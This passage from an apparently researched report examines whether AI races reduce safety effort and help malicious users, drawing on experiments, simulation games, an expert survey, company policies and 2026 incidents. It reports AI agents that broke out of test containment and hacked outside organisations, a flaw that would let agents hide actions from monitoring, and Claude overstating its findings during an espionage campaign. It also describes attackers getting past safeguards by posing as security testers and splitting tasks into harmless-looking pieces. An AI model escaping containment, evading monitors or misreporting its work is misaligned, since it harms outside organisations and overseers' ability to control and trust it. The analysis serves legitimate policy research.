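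Small changes to the prompt also altered the models' behaviour. In some runs, the prompt described how willing the company's executive was to take risks, and changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no effect on their choices. These runs therefore mostly show how a model responds to a particular prompt. They are a poor guide to what a person would do, and an even poorer guide to what a company would do, because a company answers to investors, staff and regulators.

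Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. The results therefore can't settle whether more competitors make a race riskier, a question to which Gan's and Polborn's models imply different answers.

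The language-model study reanalysed the human data and got almost exactly the same coefficients as Fernández Domingos and Han. This confirms the original calculations but is not a replication, because no new people took part. The two teams also overlap, since Fernández Domingos and Han both co-wrote the language-model study.

### Forty-three simulated races

Simulation games let people negotiate, spy and break promises, which the two-player experiment doesn't allow. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Teams choose policies and divide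 their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what follows, sometimes by rolling dice.

The 43 sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024, about half of them in Britain. Most had 8 to 12 players, drawn from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 sessions included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to.

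When research was public, the companies nearly always ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. This result is discouraging for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects a leader to use its lead to work on safety.

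In "quite a few" games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which is the kind of war that Katzke and Futerman fear. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and players often broke it. Even so, rivals coordinated in almost all the games that ended well. Teams that paused before reaching AGI often avoided a catastrophe. Players seem to have found it easier to accept waiting while the prize was still some way off.

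The designers influenced these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game around a race, gave teams conditions for winning, and made AI progress faster than they themselves expected so that players would take rapid change seriously. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it wants to cheat, which may give players the idea. A game also ends soon after somebody deploys the technology, so players don't experience the long-term consequences. Real executives have to consider their careers, families and possible lawsuits, which could make them more careful than players, although they also have far more to gain by winning.

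The paper reports the experiences of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory and on reports written for clients. They acknowledge these biases. For most findings they use words such as "often" and give no count, so the unanimous refusal to delay is more informative than the rest.

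The players' assumptions also mattered. The mostly European and American participants tended to portray China as consistent and careful about safety, and American policy as unstable, particularly after a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. These patterns are better evidence of how people interested in AI policy imagine governments than of how the governments would act.

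### What 272 experts expected

Experts can take account of things that small games leave out, such as law, public opinion and the history of other technologies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

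The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective precautions.

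| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts rated competitive dynamics as severe as malicious use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, but somewhat less likely to end in catastrophe. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably (12 to 22 percent for competition, 15 to 28 percent for weapons and cyberattacks), so the difference in likelihood may not mean much. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 27 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

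Precautions cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for the other three risks in the table. The experts may have thought that rivalry would respond well to policy. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions very briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The survey cannot show whether rivalry makes unsafe releases more likely, because it defined competitive dynamics as an AI race that increases the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts who rated this risk were estimating how much harm would follow from a link that the definition already assumed. The definition also concerns mainly accidents. Another category covered the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, by states as well as criminals, but the experts were not asked how much rivalry adds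 to such use.

The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and organisations that set standards). They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, because of the same kind of externality as in the mathematical models. The survey did not measure the size of this externality.

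Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. By that standard, the experts agreed mostly about extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such test for the severity estimates. The experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophes were, and the 16.6 percent in the table is an average of their estimates.

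It may also be too high. People who specialise in AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and some panel members had nominated themselves. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for catastrophes by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. In the survey, a financial loss of just over $100 billion would count even if nobody died. Because this threshold is so low, the survey's figures also can't be compared with the 75 percent in Gan's model.

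### Safety effort and misuse

These studies provide more evidence about safety effort than about misuse. The experiment records real choices between caution and speed, and in the simulation games, experienced people refused to wait when they were about to win. Neither the experiment nor the games had a comparison group without rivalry. The expert survey covers a much wider range of dangers, but it records beliefs about the future, not conduct.

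Agreement among the studies is also weaker support than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Han co-wrote the experiment, the language-model study and the earlier race model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, and is listed as an author of the expert survey. He also received funding for research on safety in AI races from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Saeri led the expert survey and ran the discussion where the game's facilitators compared their experiences.

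The two-player race contains no misuse, whether people or language models play it, because nobody in it can steal a company's technology or use its product to hurt someone. In Intelligence Rising, misuse comes from states and companies. Players frequently stole rivals' model weights or research secrets, and in several games American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy. This fits the argument that rivalry encourages dangerous uses by states.

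The game has no team of criminals or terrorists, however. In early versions, the designers tried other kinds of teams and found that those without advanced research or the power to regulate it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This simplification may be reasonable for a contest between great powers, but it leaves out the people who might exploit a leaked model or a weak safeguard. An experiment on misuse would need a third player who profits by attacking whichever company has the weakest protection. Researchers could then vary the prize for winning the race and see whether the companies spend less on protection when the prize is larger.

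## What AI companies have done under competition

Unlike the players in Intelligence Rising, real developers have to satisfy customers, investors and courts. They also publish and revise safety policies, so outsiders can compare a company's promises with its later actions. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its main promise to pause, but both it and OpenAI delayed work on their best models for safety reasons.

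### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

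Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment and cited competition as the reason. Anthropic described a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy because of what rivals might do.

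An appendix lists the circumstances in which Anthropic would still hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
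| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix to Anthropic's policy does not promise to delay in a close race against a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In this respect the policy resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

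Some of the policy still applies whatever rivals do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want help making chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help experts create far deadlier weapons, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly level four on the five-level scale mentioned earlier. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises only to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as the existing ones. The change could therefore affect misuse as well as accidents.

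Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. The latest of these versions, 3.4 (2026), still has an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic had also loosened earlier versions, but gave reasons unrelated to competition. In October 2024 it allowed six months between full risk assessments instead of three, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. These technical reasons could be correct, though a critic may infer that competition influenced both decisions.

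In April 2025, OpenAI added its own provision about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision.

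If OpenAI follows these conditions strictly, the provision allows very little. The first condition is hard to meet because a company seldom knows what its rivals do internally. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, complained in November 2026 about making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it didn't say what would happen to this provision.

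These documents are good evidence that rivalry affects what companies are willing to promise, since the companies say so themselves. They are weaker evidence about how it affects safety effort, because Anthropic could drop a pledge and still do all the work it would have done under it.

### Testing time and resignations

Time spent on testing is a more direct measure of safety effort. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. The claim predicts shorter reviews when rivals are close. But OpenAI was also relying on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automation can shorten a review without making it less thorough. To tell whether the reviews had become less thorough, an outsider would need to know which dangers the longer ones caught and whether the shorter ones still catch them.

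Resignations are harder to interpret. Several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, including its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI then disbanded the "superalignment" team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike had led and which worked on the safety of superintelligent systems. OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024) describes OpenAI as fending off Google and xAI at the time. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His stated reason is an insider's, and it concerns commercial priorities. It is reasonable to guess that rivals caused those priorities, but his complaint would also fit a company that simply wanted more revenue.

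### Test agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) were responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar announcements that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta said that one of its Muse models had broken into another company. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking ability.

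Agents from four developers broke into eight organisations, assuming none was counted twice. These break-ins were accidents, because the developers didn't intend their agents to attack anyone outside the tests. The full number of incidents is probably higher. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The research laboratory Transluce also reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. These agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

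The companies mostly blamed faulty containment. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, had given its model internet access. In September, a configuration error also gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

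Such explanations describe the last step before the harm, a focus that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in discussions of accidents. Competition could still explain why a company let powerful agents run before it had finished securing the tests. In the Uber case, investigators found a decision to switch off the emergency brake and a competitive motive for it. Neither Meta's nor OpenAI's explanation mentions such a decision, although a company would have little reason to publish one.

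The expense of monitoring gives some support to the idea that haste contributed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company in a race has an obvious reason to put off that expense. But OpenAI accepted it after the intrusion, when its rivals were just as close as before, so competition alone did not prevent the monitoring. OpenAI may have underestimated the danger until July.

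Growing capabilities are at least as good an explanation for the break-ins as competition. Four developers disclosed break-ins within about two months, as we would expect if models had recently become able to exploit small mistakes that earlier models would have missed. OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its strengthened research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. However, four companies that were all hurrying might also have had accidents at about the same time.

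Ordinary error also played a part. One flaw that OpenAI found in those tests was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Lapses like this also happen in software projects that have no competitors.

The best explanation for the incidents on the public record is therefore misconfiguration combined with growing capabilities. Haste is a plausible contributor, but nobody has yet traced any of these break-ins to a decision to save time.

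### Pauses and delays

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI began restricting its research on 20 July, when it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its infrastructure. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. It cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

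That work didn't prevent the September incident. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. Three weeks later, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

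OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns. This is stronger evidence against the claim than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, and did so before it reached the public.

Anthropic, too, paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

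In November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights harder to steal. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

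| Pause or delay | What had already happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training of models for release, summer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training, summer | Its models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, September | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model, from November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

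Most of these pauses were short, and three of the four followed an escape or a break-in. Ideally, a company would improve containment before its agents attack anyone. The November delay is the best example of restraint before harm, though incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere that summer had already shown what could go wrong.

Anthropic also made changes during the delay that would be hard to fake for long. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was transferring more than 100 others. The company said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. However, smaller research runs continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up some of the lost time.

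Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and began waiting 14 days before using a new model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The waiting period doesn't apply to research on safety, security or alignment, so Anthropic has to decide which projects qualify, and a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

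Anthropic's conduct did not follow its policy very closely. In February it removed its unconditional pledge to pause, and in November it delayed a model without claiming that its competitors had adequate safeguards. A pledge may be a poor guide to what a company does when its leaders are frightened, but it would matter more if they ought to be frightened and were not.

### Whether rivals gained

Altman and Brockman said that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* also reports. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Although the timing looks bad for OpenAI, Anthropic must have prepared the launch long before and would probably have gone ahead without the pause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published three days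 before the pause, already described Anthropic as "currently winning" the AI race.

Anthropic may have lost more through its own earlier restraint. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by the sceptical commentator Tech Trenches, quotes the remark. If Amodei is right, Anthropic accepted a delay while in the lead, which no team in the game Intelligence Rising would do when it was about to deploy transformative AI. But Mythos was much less decisive than the technology in the game, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting.

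In early December, nobody could yet tell whether rivals would gain from the latest delay, since the affected model was not due to start training until January. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down so that the follower can catch up, and the two then pace their development together. Anthropic may have taken the first step by slowing down. What OpenAI and Google do if they catch up will be more informative.

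### The missing comparison

Every frontier developer has competitors, so there is no group of similar companies without competitors to compare them with. Comparing one company at different times doesn't solve this, because its models, its revenue and the attention it gets from regulators all change along with its lead. OpenAI did more monitoring in August than in June, but it might have done even more if it had no rivals. The pauses therefore show that a company in a race can stop, but they leave open whether competition makes it do less for safety.

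A company without rivals might also test too little, out of overconfidence or because the people harmed by its mistakes would have no other company to switch to. So a weak safeguard is evidence of competitive pressure only if something connects the two, such as an internal message about a rival's launch date.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic says it found its models' break-ins by reviewing its own records, but Google disclosed the incidents from May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A firm has more reason to announce a pause, which makes it look responsible, than a test it skipped to meet a deadline, so the public record probably exaggerates restraint. It may also miss some restraint, such as a project that managers dropped without announcement because it seemed dangerous.

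Outsiders can't easily verify a pause either. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. But it also reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

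The companies may also have had motives other than safety for slowing down. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run. Anthropic was ahead when it called for everyone to slow down, and it stood to benefit if the order of the companies stayed the same. These possible motives don't show that the stated ones were false, but they make the pauses less reliable evidence of what the companies would do if caution meant giving up a lot.

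### Competition as a reason to be careful

Amodei thinks rivalry can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says Anthropic has tried to get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so, and that customers and journalists can sometimes have a similar effect.

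Anthropic would face the same pressure under the third row of the table from its policy, where it promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard. But the promise covers only safeguards that would be about as burdensome for Anthropic as for the rival, or less so, and it doesn't require a delay. This kind of competition seems most likely to spread improvements that are easy to make, and least likely to spread caution that gives rivals time to catch up.

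Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom. He says that Anthropic has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that the strategy therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. Amodei's account is plausible, but it rests on his own experience of recruiting. Researchers could test it by checking whether rivals adopted practices soon after losing candidates over them.

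Investors have not clearly punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of 30 November, when news of the delay came out, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. In its prospectus, Anthropic had warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

Law can give companies another reason to be careful that doesn't depend on their reputation. OpenAI has written a governance framework to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Such laws also apply to competitors, so a company that obeys them has less reason to fear that a rival will save money by taking fewer precautions. But OpenAI's framework mainly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases. The 2026 break-ins happened during training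 and testing, when customers are also least likely to notice a problem.

Reputation and liability give developers the most reason to prevent harm when the people harmed can identify the developer and complain or stop buying from it. Hugging Face could do that once OpenAI admitted responsibility. A fraud victim may never learn that the fraudster used an AI model, let alone whose, so competition for customers gives developers less reason to prevent that kind of misuse.

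## How rivalry can help malicious users

Rivalry between states or companies could give malicious users better AI tools. A company may publish a model to win users, or a competitor may steal or copy a model and guard it badly. A state may use AI to attack its competitors, or build hacking tools and then lose control of them. In each case, rivalry has helped the attacker only if they would not have had an equally good tool without it.

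### How far open models lag

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these abilities. Users can also remove the refusals that developers train into a model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

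The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by several months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. That month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate for hacking ability alone.

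| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average for the best models | 4 |
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

A four-month lag means that an open model matches a closed one released four months earlier, but it doesn't measure how much better the newest closed models are. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from February on AISI's short tasks. By June, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already appeared, with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed.

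The estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the true gap may be almost twice as large as public tests suggest. AISI may have slightly overstated the open models' lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also found that the gap in hacking ability, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed.

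Open models are also cheap. One of AISI's simulated networks has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. A long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. No defenders were watching the network, so a real attack would be harder.

### Who has misused Chinese models

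In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got an unusually full view of one attacker, a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai. The hacker used an agent running on DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable computers. When a published attack on one program failed, the agent chose a more promising program by itself. It checked a sample of about 100 of the 25,209 systems in China that exposed this second program to the internet. Three had vulnerable versions, but the agent couldn't break into any of them.

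The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 learned all this because the agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's files to the internet.

The hacker had also set up coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service and did not need its open weights, so DeepSeek could have closed the account, as OpenAI did. This case is therefore better evidence that weak safeguards help attackers than that published weights do.

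In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says hacking groups linked to the Chinese state also prefer DeepSeek, because it is cheap and has few safeguards against hacking. TeamT5 had seen no attack using Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and thinks hackers find it too expensive to run. However, it couldn't always tell which model a group had used. It also found that these groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though the increase may have other causes.

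Criminals are also interested in GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get the model to help with hacking. A second Axios article, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), mentions that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

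### Why companies publish

Competition probably explains much of this publishing, but it may be ordinary commercial competition. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point said that criminals were already using Alibaba's Qwen to develop malicious software. In ETN's *Kyberrikolliset käyttävät jo uusia kiinalaisia tekoälymalleja*, he attributed Alibaba's release to a wish to compete with DeepSeek, another Chinese company, and saw no larger state plot. Companies competing for customers would have much the same reason to publish even if no government sought dominance.

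Governments may also encourage open models to gain influence abroad, as Xi's proposal for a BRICS open-source community suggests. It is hard to say how many fewer open models developers would release if governments stopped caring about influence, because winning users is enough reason to release them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a partial counter-example to the idea that rivals publish recklessly. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish safety checks and said only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai was openly challenging Anthropic's Mythos, yet it borrowed much of Anthropic's language about limited access. Rivalry may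 have encouraged Z.ai to copy some of Anthropic's caution as well as its model's abilities.

The precautions did not work well after release. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic also found that fairly simple techniques could bypass the safeguards, although Anthropic is a competitor. A two-week delay gives selected defenders a head start, but the company still loses control of the model when it publishes it.

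### Theft and copying

A thief who takes a model's weights can remove its safeguards and escape monitoring, just as someone who downloads published weights can. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. The leak shows how easily weights can spread, but it isn't evidence that rivalry makes them spread, since Meta shared the model to help research.

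Training on a rival's answers (distillation) is more clearly a product of rivalry. In a report on threats in late 2025, Google said attempts to extract its models' abilities this way had increased over the previous year, and treated them as theft of intellectual property. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations come from companies that compete with the alleged copiers.

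The original developer can't monitor how people use a model distilled from its own, and the distilled model refuses harmful requests only if its new developer trains it to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without refusing when the British and American institutes tested it. But Moonshot could have added stronger safeguards whether or not it had distilled Claude.

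It is also unclear how much hacking ability a copier gains. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, CAISI gives Kimi K3 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged about 76 percent. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model that refuses to write exploits may give a copier few examples to learn from. If so, a developer that restricts dangerous functions also protects them from being copied.

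Evidence from an earlier model complicates this explanation. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security researcher's blog post, reports that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai allegedly distilled it from, on a private hacking test. A pure copy should not beat its source, so either the allegation was wrong or Z.ai had added a good deal of its own work. In both cases, stopping the copying would have held Z.ai back less than its accusers imply.

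Copying a model helps criminals mainly when the copier publishes its version or offers it through a poorly guarded service. Rivalry can also make theft harder, since a company that fears losing its lead has a commercial reason to protect its weights. Anthropic cited better protection against theft as one reason for its November delay. That protection would keep the model from criminals even if Anthropic were concerned only about China.

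### Espionage with a closed model

States can also misuse AI directly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code two months earlier to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, prepared ways to break in and searched for valuable data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and Telepolis' *Chiny przeszły do ofensywy. Używają w tym celu sztucznej inteligencji* gives the same figure. The hackers falsely presented the work to Claude as authorised security testing and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

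This account calls for caution. Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other security firms could have used to check it. The 80 to 90 percent figure is the company's own estimate, and Anthropic has long argued for tighter chip controls on China, so the story helped its case. But Anthropic also reported some unflattering details, including that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

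TeamT5 later reported that a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company, posed as an engineer running security tests, and got Claude Code to help it move through the network. This separate case makes the general method more believable, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures. Google's threat analysts, writing about late 2025, had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the danger.

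GTG-1002 is a clear case of misuse by a competitor state, if Anthropic identified the group correctly. It is weaker evidence that competition for dominance in AI caused the misuse. Governments spied on foreign companies and agencies long before anyone talked about an AI race, and China would still want their secrets if it had no ambition to lead in AI. Competition might change which companies China's hackers attack, or how many, but Anthropic's list of targets is too general to show whether it does.

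The campaign also shows that keeping a model closed does not always prevent misuse, since the hackers never had the model's weights. But Anthropic detected them and banned their accounts, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

### When a state loses its own weapon

In the best-known leak of a state hacking tool, which did not involve AI, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit called EternalBlue in April 2017. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had held the exploit, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to let an attacker take over a computer remotely. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the leak, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

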